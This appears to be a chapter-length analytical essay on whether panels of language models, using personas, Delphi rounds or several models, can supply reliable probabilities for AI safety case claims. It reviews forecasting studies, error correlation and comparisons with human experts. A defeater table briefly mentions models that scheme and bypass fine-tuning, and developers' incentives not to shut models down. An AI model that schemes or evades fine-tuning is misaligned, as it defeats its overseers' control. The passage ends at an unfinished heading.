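The idea that a crowd of models could replace a crowd of people became popular in 2024, when Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues found that the median forecast of twelve models on 31 questions was statistically indistinguishable from the forecast of 925 people. No model could have had access to the outcomes, because the events had not yet happened. But with 31 questions the study could detect only a large difference, and models have changed so much since then that it is now mainly of historical interest.

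Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, tested several ways of pooling forecasts from 15 models, which ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models answered 254 questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction market that uses play money, and could not search the internet. Douven compared the methods on the 94 questions that resolved after every model's training data ended. The methods that use learned weights got them from the 160 older questions.

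| Forecast on the 94 clean questions | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 |
| Plain average | 0.313 |
| Neural network trained on older questions | 0.264 |
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Formula using two models | 0.243 |
| Weighted combination (logistic regression) trained on older questions | 0.241 |

The two trained methods beat every individual model, which means every model did worse than always answering 50%. Averaging their answers did not fix this. The models must have given confident answers that were often wrong, and too many were wrong in the same direction for the errors to cancel.

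Douven attributes the success of the weighted combination to differences between the models' errors. As evidence, Douven notes that models whose errors were less like the others' tended to receive more weight (a rank correlation of 0.48), while the weights had almost no relation to accuracy. Nine of the fifteen models received negative weights. With only fifteen models, however, a correlation of 0.48 could easily be due to chance.

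Another, simpler explanation for most of the improvement could be that the two-model formula makes the forecasts less confident, which an organiser could do with one model. The formula subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and applies the logistic function to the difference. Because the difference must lie between −1 and 1, the new probability must lie between 27% and 73%, which is no use to an assessor who needs 99.3%. The formula scores 0.070 better than the plain average, but always answering 50% scores 0.063 better than that average.

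Douven's results on contamination are more convincing. On the original 208 questions, many of which resolved before the newer models' training ended, the small models' average forecast had a Brier score 35.8% higher (worse) than that of the large commercial models. On the clean questions, the gap fell to 8.9%. The ranking of individual models also changed a lot, with Claude Opus dropping from second place to ninth. An organiser who picks panellists by their scores on old questions may be picking models that have memorised the answers. Contamination can also distort measured dependence, because models that have memorised the same outcomes will look accurate and alike on those questions.

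In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) let their models use research from the time of each question. They took five models and 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament, and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among the models, with at most three from any one. The best combination had two forecasts from a model they had trained specially for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4, which was only the third most accurate model on its own, lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

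Aitchison and colleagues judged which models were alike by comparing their predictions with one another rather than with the outcomes. This avoids the problem of the shared outcome, but a model can differ from the rest because it has information the others lack or because it is wrong, and the comparison doesn't distinguish the two. Grok 4 improved the score of the team of models, which suggests its differences were useful. However, the researchers chose the best of 101 possible teams on the same 113 questions they scored it on, so its advantage may be smaller on new questions. They also report no margins of error.

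The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the panel already has. The same is true outside language models. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025), averaging a collection of disease-forecasting models reduced the error by 34%, whereas unbiased models with unrelated errors would have reduced it by 97%. The collection consisted of a few families whose members made almost the same mistakes.

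### An accurate panel may owe little to pooling

Language models have become very good forecasters, at least on tournament questions. In summer 2026 Metaculus compared a team of ten leading bots (automated forecasting systems built on language models) with ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). A lead of that size means they gave about 0.3% more probability, in relative terms, to what actually happened. A year earlier the professionals had won by 20 points.

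The bots' accuracy doesn't show that they are independent, because two very different panels can have almost the same accuracy. In one, each of ten panellists is typically 5 points from the true probability, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. Their average is typically off by 4.8 points, so using ten panellists instead of one improves accuracy very little. In the other, each of the ten is typically off by 15 points, but their errors are unrelated and their average is typically off by 4.7 points. Only the second panel owes its accuracy to pooling. In the first, agreement among all ten is hardly more reassuring than one panellist's answer.

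The Metaculus results suggest that the bots are closer to the first kind. In the spring round, a team of the two best bots did better than the top bot alone, but teams of up to ten did only about as well as the pair. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Larger teams included worse bots, and any independence those bots added did not make up for their weaker forecasts. The four best individual forecasters in the summer were all human. The teams still tied, either because pooling helped the bots more or because weaker professionals held their own team back.

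Some of the bots' accuracy may also come from prediction-market prices, which would not exist for a safety case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in 2026 that models had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. On some questions in ForecastBench, the institute's own benchmark, entrants receive the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly did better after allowing for the number of entrants.

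Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to a market "will move when the market moves". If ten panellists start from the same price, they will all be accurate or all make the same error, depending on whether the price is right. Nobody runs a market on whether one developer's executives would order a shutdown, so a panel assessing this claim would have no market price to start from.

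### Claims that never resolve

Forecasting tournaments use questions about events that will either happen or not by a set date, usually within a few months. A leaf claim may never resolve this way. The shutdown claim gets a real test only if the developer's model becomes dangerous while it is in use, and without such an emergency nobody finds out whether 90% was a good estimate. A low estimate may also persuade the developer to improve the protocol, and then nobody will test the original claim.

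An organiser can therefore only measure a panel's shared errors on other questions, and there are good reasons to doubt that the result will carry over. Tournament organisers choose questions that the public can settle from published sources, and a language model with a search engine is well equipped to answer them. Evidence about a shutdown protocol is more likely to be confidential, so the models would have to rely more on general ideas about how companies behave.

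Before scoring, Aitchison's team changed every pooled forecast above 95% to 95% and every one below 5% to 5%. This sensibly limits the penalty for an overconfident mistake, but it means that their experiment provides no evidence about probabilities below 5% or above 95%, the range that most leaves need.

Even without such limits, checking a panel in that range takes a great many questions. Suppose the panel gives 99.3% to each of 600 claims. About four should turn out false if the panel is right, and about ten if the correct figure is 98.3%. Chance could quite often hide a difference of that size, so several hundred resolved claims would be only just enough to reveal a one-point error. The 100-question check that Barrett and colleagues ran on their safety-case panel could not reveal one. The organiser would need still more questions if the claims depended on each other, as leaves about the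 same developer often do.

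## The one-model panel built for a safety case, and what personas add

Barrett and colleagues wanted to try the Delphi method on a safety case but lacked the access and time to engage human experts. They instead simulated a panel with one small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They knew of no earlier such panel, so they tested it on ordinary forecasting questions before asking it about doubts in a safety case.

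### How the panel works

The panel has fifty panellists but only forty personas, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics" and "Futurist - Technology Focus". A program deals out the personas in order, so ten of them appear twice. Each question goes through at most five rounds:

1. The program sends each panellist a prompt with a persona, a description of the question and, after the first round, a summary of the earlier answers. The panellist replies with a probability between 0% and 100%.
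2. The program calculates the mean and standard deviation of the fifty answers. If the standard deviation is below 10 percentage points, it counts this as consensus and stops.
3. Otherwise, it sends everyone the group's statistics and the individual responses, and asks again.
4. At the end, it takes a weighted average. A panellist's weight is 1 divided by the standard deviation of that panellist's own answers across the rounds, so those who change their answers least count the most.

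Barrett's team used a high temperature of 1.5 because RAND's guidance recommends seeking diverse perspectives. They found that the answers were too similar at 0 and useless at 2, and that anything between 1 and 1.75 gave much the same results.

Their main argument for the method is that it is reproducible and transparent. A regulator who doubts an estimate could run the published program again, read every prompt, and remove a piece of evidence to see how the estimate changes, whereas a human panel is hard to reconvene. These are real advantages, and they don't require the panellists to be independent.

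### A test on 100 forecasting questions

Barrett's team tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus had posted after 1 December 2023. GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023, so the model could not have memorised the outcomes. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus community and was better calibrated. The team says the comparison was unfair to the panel, because people on Metaculus could follow the news until each question closed, in some cases more than six months after the model's data ended.

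Good calibration is not enough to show that a panel can forecast. If 35 of the 100 events happened, somebody who answered 35% every time would be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them. The result is also hard to reconcile with Spiro's test on 568 Metaculus questions, where the larger GPT-4o did hardly better than answering 50% every time and the human community did far better. With only 100 questions, the panel's advantage in calibration could be partly luck.

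The panel's answers tended to vary more on the questions it got wrong, though chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 19 (p = 0.053). Dalkey found something similar with his students. Barrett's team suggest that when the model has few reliable patterns to draw on, different calls use different fragments of what it has learned.

A simpler explanation is that a forecast near 50% has more room to vary than one near 95%, and is also more likely to turn out wrong. The spread might then give an organiser little information beyond the average. Even if the link is real, it doesn't help on questions where all fifty panellists confidently agree on a wrong answer.

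Barrett's team could have used the same data to test whether the panellists' errors were independent. Fifty first-round answers to each of 100 questions with known outcomes give 5,000 errors, plenty to estimate an error correlation. The team could also have used the ten duplicated personas to test whether personas bring out different knowledge. If they do, two panellists with the same persona should make more similar errors than two with different personas. The team reported neither test, although both would have needed almost no extra work.

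### Eight doubts about a safety case

Barrett's team then asked the panel how likely it was that each of eight defeaters would be sustained, meaning that investigation would confirm the doubt. The defeaters came from a published template for arguing that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. They ran the whole procedure ten times and reported the mean and standard deviation.

| Defeater | Mean of ten runs | Standard deviation |
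|---|---|---|
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
| Developers have incentives not to shut models down | 67% | 6 points |
| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Evaluators under pressure may bias the tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have limited visibility of enhancements to the model | 62% | 7 points |
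| Threat actors' datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Models scheme and bypass fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

Seven of the eight estimates lie between 62% and 73%, although the doubts concern very different things. Whether serious attacks stay undisclosed depends on how companies and governments behave after a breach, while whether aggregated scores miss real capabilities depends on how testers design a benchmark. A knowledgeable panel might arrive at 69% for the first and 68% for the second, but so might a model that assigns a probability of about two-thirds to almost any plausible-sounding doubt.

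There is some reason to suspect the second explanation. *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, the twelve-model forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues, found an acquiescence bias in its models, a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. The wording could also matter. If the prompts resembled the short descriptions in the table, "cyber risks may outpace monitoring" is almost certainly true when read literally, and it isn't clear what the 71% refers to.

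Barrett's team wanted such estimates to help developers decide which defeaters to investigate first. Their proposed score adds a defeater's probability to the confidence the developer would gain by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required. All three terms have adjustable weights. Their worked example uses invented probabilities instead of the panel's. The panel's probabilities for seven of the defeaters are so close that, if the score used them, the developer's own guesses about effort would largely determine the order.

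The panel is not repeatable enough to rank those seven reliably either. On average it rated the doubt about monitoring two points above the doubt about undisclosed attacks. If single-run results are roughly normally distributed, one run of each would reverse that order about 40% of the time. The panel clearly separated scheming from the other doubts, but an organiser would need other evidence that 19% is about right.

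### What the ten reruns measure

The standard deviations of 4 to 7 points measure how repeatable the estimates are, not how accurate, but they also give some evidence about whether the panellists answer independently. Suppose that in each run fifty panellists answered independently, given what the model knows, and that their equally weighted answers had a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard deviation of their average between runs would then be only 10/√50, or 1.4 points. Barrett's results varied three to five times as much, roughly what we would expect from averaging two to six such answers.

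The feedback may be one reason. Every panellist sees the same summary from the second round on, so an average that happens to start high may stay high. The unequal weights could also let a few panellists dominate the average. In other cases, the panel may have reached the fifth round with a spread still above 10 points. The published figures do not show how much each factor contributed. Fifty calls to one model should at least average out the random variation between calls, but this procedure seems to have done that rather badly.

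For the forecasting questions, Barrett's team also calculated much wider intervals by treating each estimate as if it rested on ten observations. For an estimate of 70%, this gives a 95% interval from roughly 40% to 90%. Nothing about the panel justifies choosing ten, and a hundred would have made the interval much narrower. Still, the wider interval conveys the uncertainty better than "70%, give or take 5".

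### Consensus, weights and temperature

The stopping rule treats a small spread as evidence that the experts have come to agree. When all the panellists run on one model, the spread may be small because they were alike from the start. The organiser can also shrink the spread by lowering the temperature, and a low enough setting would produce "consensus" in the first round. The panel would then stop before anyone had seen a summary, so the Delphi method would amount to averaging repeated calls to the model.

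A limit of 10 points is also very loose for claims that need to be nearly certain. Suppose 45 panellists answer 99% and five answer 70%. The standard deviation is 8.7 points, so the program stops and reports about 96%. In an argument with seven such components, using 96% instead of 99% for each lowers confidence in the whole from about 93% to 76%. Helmer's procedure would have required the five dissenters to give their reasons, and one of them might have mentioned the time a manager delayed a shutdown.

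The weights have some justification in human panels, because Dalkey's holdouts tended to be more accurate than students who changed their answers. But those students differed in what they knew, and a person who knows the answer has a good reason to keep it. When all the panellists share one base model, a panellist may keep its answer because its persona leads to a stereotyped one, or by chance.

The weights can be extremely unequal. Suppose one panellist answers 80%, 80% and 81% over three rounds, while another answers 60%, 70% and 75% after considering the others' answers. The first gets about 13 times the weight of the second. A panellist who gives the same number every round has a standard deviation of zero, so the formula would give it infinite weight unless the program sets a limit. If the panel stops after one round, the standard deviations can't be calculated, so the formula gives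 no weights.

Temperature was supposed to make the panel more diverse. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word or part of a word. Changing the temperature from 1 to T raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature above 1 therefore shifts probability from likely candidates to unlikely ones, but it adds no facts about the question.

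Raising the temperature can even make the average worse. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers 70% six times in ten, 80% three times in ten and 20% one time in ten. Its average answer is 68%. At a temperature of 1.5, the three answers have probabilities of about 52%, 33% and 16%, so the average falls to about 65%, only because the outlying answer of 20% has become more common. Averaging more calls wouldn't remove this shift, because the result would tend to settle closer to 65%.

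Barrett's team say that getting similar results at temperatures between 1 and 1.75 made them more confident that the method is stable. This suggests that their results don't depend on one particular temperature. But the results would also be similar if temperature added only noise, which averaging then removed.

### The precision a safety case needs

The panel's variation of 4 to 7 points would probably be smaller near the required 99.3% per component, because estimates near 99% have much less room to vary than estimates near 70%. If the panel's log odds varied equally at both levels, a standard deviation of 5 points at 70% would shrink to about 0.2 points at 99.3%. If all seven components shifted together by that much, confidence in the whole argument would move only between about 94% and 96%.

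The panel might therefore be repeatable enough for a safety case, but there is no evidence that it is accurate enough, because an error shared by the whole panel could be many times larger than 0.2 points without showing up in the reruns or in a test of only 100 questions. The panel also tended to avoid extreme probabilities, so it may seldom give an answer as high as 99.3% even when one is justified.

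Barrett and his co-authors call their results preliminary, doubt that anyone can reach such high confidence in claims about the future, and say that the method needs more testing on questions from safety cases. In the meantime, they expect safety cases to use human experts, alone or assisted by language models. They also suggest a mixed panel, in which people see the models' forecasts and reasons and then add recent information and knowledge of their field.

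GPT-4o-mini is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model would probably forecast much better. But the panellists would be no more independent, because all fifty would share the new model's errors. In a one-model panel, any real differences would have to come mainly from the personas.

### What a persona changes

A persona can change what a panellist writes without changing the estimate. For example, an economist persona and an engineer persona may give different reasons for the same estimate of 70%. A persona can also change the estimate without making the panel more accurate. It makes pooling more useful only if it makes the panellist's errors less like the others', and experiments that measure only opinions or estimates cannot show whether it does.

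Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, tested how much personas vary the opinions models express. Seven models answered 100 open-ended questions from real conversations, such as what is wrong with capitalism. Yao compared answers given without a persona with answers from twenty personas, described at four levels of detail, from one sentence naming an occupation to a description that included a biography of about 150 words. Another model extracted the separate opinions from each answer, and Yao measured how much those opinions differed in meaning.

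The one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in diversity of opinion on most of the models. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location did not reliably increase diversity further, and reduced it on three of the seven models. Raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1 and telling the model to consider diverse perspectives each had a negligible effect.

Barrett's short job titles therefore look like a sensible choice. They probably added more variety to the panel's reasoning than the high temperature did, although Yao did not test temperatures as high as 1.5. Yao also found that full biographies increased the number of distinct kinds of opinion by 46% when personas answered separately, but by only 15% in group discussions, where they could read each other's contributions.

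Questions about what is wrong with capitalism have no answer key, so this experiment can't show whether the additional opinions were correct. Such opinions would help a Delphi panel most if they included a consideration that the other panellists had missed and that ought to change the estimate.

Personas do much less to vary numerical estimates, at least in economics. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025), in *Prompting for Policy*, gave GPT-4o 2,368 personas and asked each to complete 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. The standard deviation of inflation forecasts for the current year was typically 0.16 percentage points among the human forecasters and 0.03 among the personas. Across variables and forecast horizons, the personas' spread ranged from about a quarter to one twenty-fourth of the human spread. For most of the forecasts, the middle half of the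 personas typically gave exactly the same number.

The selection of personas probably contributed to this. Iadisernia and Camassa started with about 370 million descriptions and kept only those that were neutral in tone and focused on euro-area monetary policy. They rejected, for example, a technologist who thought central banks were an obstacle to growth. A panel chosen to include personas with strong, conflicting theories might have disagreed more.

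The personas' median forecast was about as accurate as the human panel's, but so was the median of 100 calls with no persona. The average difference in error between the two sets of calls was 0.01 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Iadisernia and Camassa list earlier survey medians among the information in the prompt, so some of GPT-4o's accuracy may have come from the human panel. If so, the model started from a figure that already combined human forecasts, and every persona started from the same figure.

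Other experiments have found larger effects. Iadisernia and Camassa mention that Hansen and colleagues replicated the equivalent American survey with personas based on its participants, and found that forecasts were less accurate without the personas. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026), a study of the failure to forecast inflation in 2021, found that senior and junior personas gave systematically different forecasts. It calls the effect "real but superficial", because the description makes the model draw on different patterns in economic writing without giving it different economic beliefs.

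That distinction matters less for pooling than it may seem. If writing by older economists contains a useful warning about inflation that the model would otherwise neglect, a persona that brings it out improves the panel, whether or not the model believes anything. But a persona can just as easily bring out a cliché about older economists.

### Personas in place of security experts

Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) studied security, which is closer to the subject of Barrett's safety case. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, they surveyed six people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks. They then gave six language models personas matching the six people's jobs, experience and industries, and had each model complete the same survey ten times.

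The models' answers had little similarity to the real experts' answers, and in most cases the similarity was zero on the researchers' scale. The models also agreed little with each other and only partly with their own earlier runs. Giarimpampa and colleagues observed that the human experts gave varied and sometimes conflicting answers, while the personas tended towards moderate ones that resembled general advice on best practice.

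Some of the mismatch comes from missing information rather than poor judgement. The survey asked about things like how many alerts a team receives each day and which tools it uses, and a model can't work out a particular team's answers from a job title. But the mismatch still illustrates what a persona lacks. A model told that it is a security manager at a hospital may write like one, but it doesn't know what happened at that hospital last year.

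The published prompt also appears to ask for all six experts' answers in a single reply. If so, the model wrote the later experts' answers with the earlier ones in its context, and the personas did not answer separately. Barrett's panel avoids this in its first round by giving each panellist a separate model call.

In a second test, the models estimated what percentage of the 20 practitioners in an earlier survey had chosen each answer. Their estimates were highly consistent between runs and similar across models. They reproduced the general shape of the human results but overestimated how common rare answers were. In a third test, the models tried to reproduce annual industry surveys from 2017 to 2025 but hardly tracked the changes from year to year.

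The models' answers were therefore stable when they described a population but not when they imitated individuals, and they did not closely match the human answers in either case. Giarimpampa and colleagues recommend using simulated experts to try out a survey or generate hypotheses, but not to replace real experts. The models they tested were fairly old for a study published in August 2026, and two were very small, so newer ones might do better.

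### Whether personas make different mistakes

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, directly measured whether personas make different errors, which can't be inferred from a panel being more varied or imitating human experts poorly. Ji gave one model, GPT-5.5 Chat, three personas: a sceptic who looked for contradictions and gaps, an advocate who looked for ways the evidence supported the claim, and a domain expert who checked the details. All three read the same evidence and judged whether it supported a claim, which is close to what an assessor does with a leaf node. Ji used 1,950 examples with known answers from six collections.

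| Pair of personas | Error correlation, all examples | Lowest and highest in any collection |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic and advocate | 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.98 |
| Sceptic and domain expert | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.87 |
| Advocate and domain expert | 0.86 | 0.67 to 0.93 |

The three correlations average 0.67, so the three personas are worth about 1.3 independent panellists. Some of the correlation may come from discussion, because the personas read each other's arguments before giving their final answers. The domain expert, the persona most like Barrett's, added very little beyond the advocate.

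(The correlation between their errors was above 0.75 in five of the six collections.)

The sceptic made more distinctive mistakes, especially on claims drawn from Wikipedia and scientific papers. This may come more from its instructions than from any additional knowledge. A persona told to look for faults will wrongly reject more good claims, and one told to defend claims will wrongly accept more bad ones. The two then make errors on different claims, even if both would assign the same probability to every claim.

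In a panel that gives probabilities, such instructions would lower one panellist's estimate and raise another's. Averaging the estimates could cancel the model's own tendency to agree with claims, but only if the organiser chose the right balance of personas. A panel with too many sceptics would be too pessimistic.

Ji also tried to improve the personas by having a model rewrite their prompts based on the panel's mistakes. On 120 new examples, the best of seven rewritten versions raised accuracy from 53% to 59%. The gain came from seven cases where the original panel had abstained and the new one answered correctly. It was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of versions tested.

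No other version solved an example that the best one had missed. All eight, including the original, failed on the same 49 of the 120 examples. If their failures had been independent, with the same individual error rates, all eight would have failed together on about 0.2 examples on average.

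## Delphi panels run on several models and compared with human experts

If changing the persona leaves most of a model's mistakes in place, changing the model might change more of them. Scalable Delphi, a 2026 procedure for running Delphi panels on language models, was tested with the same personas on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so the two models can be compared directly. The tests also repeated three studies in which human experts had answered the same questions.

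A panel has five panellists, all running on the same model. For cybersecurity questions, the personas are a defensive security specialist, a malware reverse engineer, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. In the first round, each panellist reads the evidence and separately gives an estimate with a short reason. A mediator, another call to a language model, then summarises the anonymous estimates and reasons without recommending a value. In the second round, each panellist reads the summary and revises or confirms its estimate.

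Model panels are attractive mainly because they are faster and cheaper than human ones. For a study of ransomware in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity experts to find nine who would take part, and they write that such a process takes weeks or months. The GPT-5.1 version of the same study took 11 minutes and cost $11.

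### Predicting scores that are already known

The developers began with questions that have known answers. Three benchmarks, BountyBench, Cybench and CyberGym, measure how well AI agents (models equipped with tools to carry out tasks) handle software security problems. For each of 73 success rates on these benchmarks, the developers hid the rate, showed the panel the other agents' rates along with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the missing figure.

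For both models, the estimates correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. On Cybench, GPT-5.1's panel was off by 4.5 percentage points on average and Opus 4.1's by 4.9. These errors rose to 18.9 and 13.4 points when the developers asked for the scores without showing any other agents' results, so the models had not simply memorised them.

This is a good result, but the task is easier than estimating a leaf probability. Three coding tools scored 87.5%, 90% and 90% on BountyBench's repair tasks, so anyone who saw two of these scores could make a decent guess at the third. Nobody has comparable measurements of how likely similar developers are to shut down a dangerous model.

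The estimates generally improved as the panel received more evidence, but one of the developers' examples of this is less convincing than they suggest. When a panellist saw only anonymous scores, it estimated the missing one at 32.5% because that fitted the progression. When it was given names and descriptions, it reasoned that GPT-4o was weaker than two Claude models but "clearly stronger than o3-mini", which had scored 22.5%, and answered about 30%. The developers call both answers reasonable, but Murray and colleagues put GPT-4o's score on Cybench at 12.5%. If that is the figure the panel had to predict, the added evidence made the panellist's explanation much better but left its estimate more than 17 points too high.

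The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty. The ranges they gave contained the true rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, whereas their central estimates were comparatively well calibrated. On CyberGym, the benchmark with the most data, each of the five models tested had an average gap of 2.1 to 4.5 points between predicted and actual rates. A gap of that size would be acceptable for many purposes, but it is too large for a leaf that needs 99.3% confidence.

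### Changing the persona and changing the model

The comparison that bears most directly on independence is between two panellists who share a model and two who share a persona:

| Average difference between two panellists' estimates | Round one | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Different personas, same model | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Same persona, different models | 4.8 points | 4.4 points |

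Before feedback, changing the model shifted an estimate twice as much as changing the persona, which shifted it by 2.4 points. The personas' true effect is probably smaller, because two calls with the same persona would also differ a little by chance.

Feedback then reduced the difference between personas by about four-fifths, but the difference between models by less than a tenth. Each panellist saw a summary of its own panel only, so each panel settled on its own model's answer. An organiser who ran one panel would get five estimates about half a point apart, and could not tell from them that the same five personas on another company's model would have settled more than four points away.

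The reasons panellists wrote in the repeated ransomware study are consistent with this. The developers had another model classify 1,862 reasons, from people and models, by the kinds of argument they contained. Only 0.6% of the human experts' reasons cited the panel's average or other feedback, compared with 46% of GPT-5.1's and 50% of Opus 4.1's. These percentages cover both rounds, but panellists had no feedback to cite in round one, so nearly all the models' second-round reasons must have cited it. GPT-5.1 also referred to its assigned role or background in 19% of its reasons, and Opus 4.1 did so in 10%, whereas the human experts never mentioned theirs.

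In the first version of the work, the developers also replaced all five security experts with copies of a single persona, a careful forecaster with no special knowledge of security. This moved the average estimate by only 3.0 points on GPT-5.1 and 1.9 on Opus 4.1. They concluded that the Delphi structure explained the good calibration more than the personas' knowledge did. That doesn't follow, because both sets of panels used the Delphi structure. A model that gave much the same answer however the organiser arranged the calls would produce the same result.

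Using two models therefore adds more variety than using two personas, but the table compares estimates with each other, not with the truth. The Cybench figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated the two models' errors are. If errors of 4.5 and 4.9 points were uncorrelated, the two panels would typically be √(4.5² + 4.9²), or about 6.7 points, apart. If the panels were 4.4 points apart, the error correlation would be about 0.56, making the two models worth about 1.3 independent ones. The 4.4 points may not hold for Cybench, so this is only an indication, but it is in the same range as the correlations other researchers have measured between models.

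### Two human panels, 16.6 points apart

Attempts to quantify AI risks are still at an early stage (*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025), and there are few human studies to compare a panel of language models with. One is a pilot by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed in creating malware with a language model's help, if a given Cybench task were the hardest the model could solve. They told the experts that the probability without a model was 25%.

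The experts worked in two groups during a two-hour online workshop. For each of five tasks, they wrote down an estimate, looked at the others' estimates, talked for five minutes and answered again. These are the averages of their final answers, with the time that the fastest human team needed for each task:

| Hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun (7 minutes) | 28.3% | 27.0% |
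| Network Tools (42 minutes) | 41.5% | 27.7% |
| Unbreakable (2 hours 3 minutes) | 39.0% | 30.0% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail (4 hours 4 minutes) | 58.3% | 33.0% |
| Frog WAF (5 hours 30 minutes) | 71.7% | 38.0% |

The groups differed by 16.6 points on average and by nearly 34 on the hardest task, where at least one group must have been about 17 points or more from the truth. But the panellists within each group agreed closely. Group A's final answers on that task were 70%, 70% and 75%, and both of group B's were 38%, so an organiser who had convened only one group would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

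Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to be much of a guide to real malware, which involves many connected problems. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about how hard a task was and more about whether it resembled a real network. The members of each group were therefore not independent of each other by the end. The groups were also tiny, with four and three people giving usable answers at the start, and three and two by the third task.

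Scalable Delphi's GPT-5.1 panel came closer to group A than the two human groups were to each other. In the first version of the results, it was 5.0 points from group A on average, and Opus 4.1's panel was 12.8 points away. The developers use the gap between the human groups to judge how much disagreement is normal, which is fair, but it makes the test very easy to pass. Somebody who knew nothing about security and answered 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% would be only 3.5 points from group A, which is closer than GPT-5.1, although it is easy to pick such numbers after seeing the answers. The human experts and the models all started from the same 25% and saw the tasks in order of difficulty, and some of the human experts said that this order had tempted them to raise their estimate each time.

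### Where the panels part company

In their ransomware study, Murray and colleagues used a larger human panel, of nine experts, and asked for more kinds of estimate. For attacks by organised criminals on small companies, the experts estimated the chance that each step would succeed, the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the cost of the damage. They answered alone, discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again.

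Murray's team also ran its own panel, with five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The simulated experts disagreed with each other less than the real ones did. A second round did not significantly change the quality of their estimates, so the team used only one. The team suspects the personas may have been too similar.

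Probabilities may be easier to agree on simply because they can't go above 100%, and the human experts also agreed more closely on them. When Scalable Delphi repeated the study, the quantities were again harder to agree on. The table gives the median final answers for a scenario in which attackers have a model that can solve the hardest benchmark tasks.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
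|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

The risk model multiplies these two quantities. Multiplying the medians roughly implies about 8,400 attempted attacks a year for GPT-5.1's panel, 12,000 for the human panel and 157,500 for Opus 4.1's panel. The two language models' estimates differ by a factor of almost 19, and their average is far above the human panel's estimate.

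An organiser could not have learned from the panellists' explanations why the two panels gave very different numbers. In the second round, every panellist on both models mentioned limits such as law enforcement, the capacity of criminal services and a shortage of new victims. They differed only in how much growth they thought these limits would allow. Across the whole study, the kinds of argument panellists used explained just 1.8% of the variation in their estimates beyond what the panel and the question already explained. Asking panellists for reasons is still good practice.

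Oddly, one Claude model gave quantities well below the human experts', while another estimated almost six times as many attackers as the experts did. The two teams used different prompts as well as different models, so the difference can't be attributed to the models alone. Someone who ran one of these panels would have had little warning of how much the result depended on the choice of model or prompt.

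In the third human study, *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019), experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Their uncertainty grew rapidly after 2100. For a world 5°C warmer, they gave a 5% chance that ice sheets would add more than 7.5 metres by 2200. Scalable Delphi's panels answered the same questions for dates up to 2300, and their estimates differed more from the human experts' estimates for later dates.

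The developers also gave GPT-5.1's panel a few years of measurements made after the original study. These showed almost no departure from the earlier trend. For Greenland, the difference was 0.1 millimetres, with a margin of error of 0.6. With this evidence in the prompt, the panel's median estimates fell by about 20% for every date and for both temperature scenarios. The median for 2300 in the warmer scenario fell from 1,178 to 941 millimetres.

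The developers claim only that the panel can take in new observations, not that a fall of this size is right. It is hard to see why a few uneventful years should lower the estimate for 2300 by about the same proportion as the estimates for much nearer dates. The panel certainly responded to the added text, but testing whether it responded to the evidence would require adding measurements that should make no difference and checking whether the estimates stayed the same.

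### The ransom question

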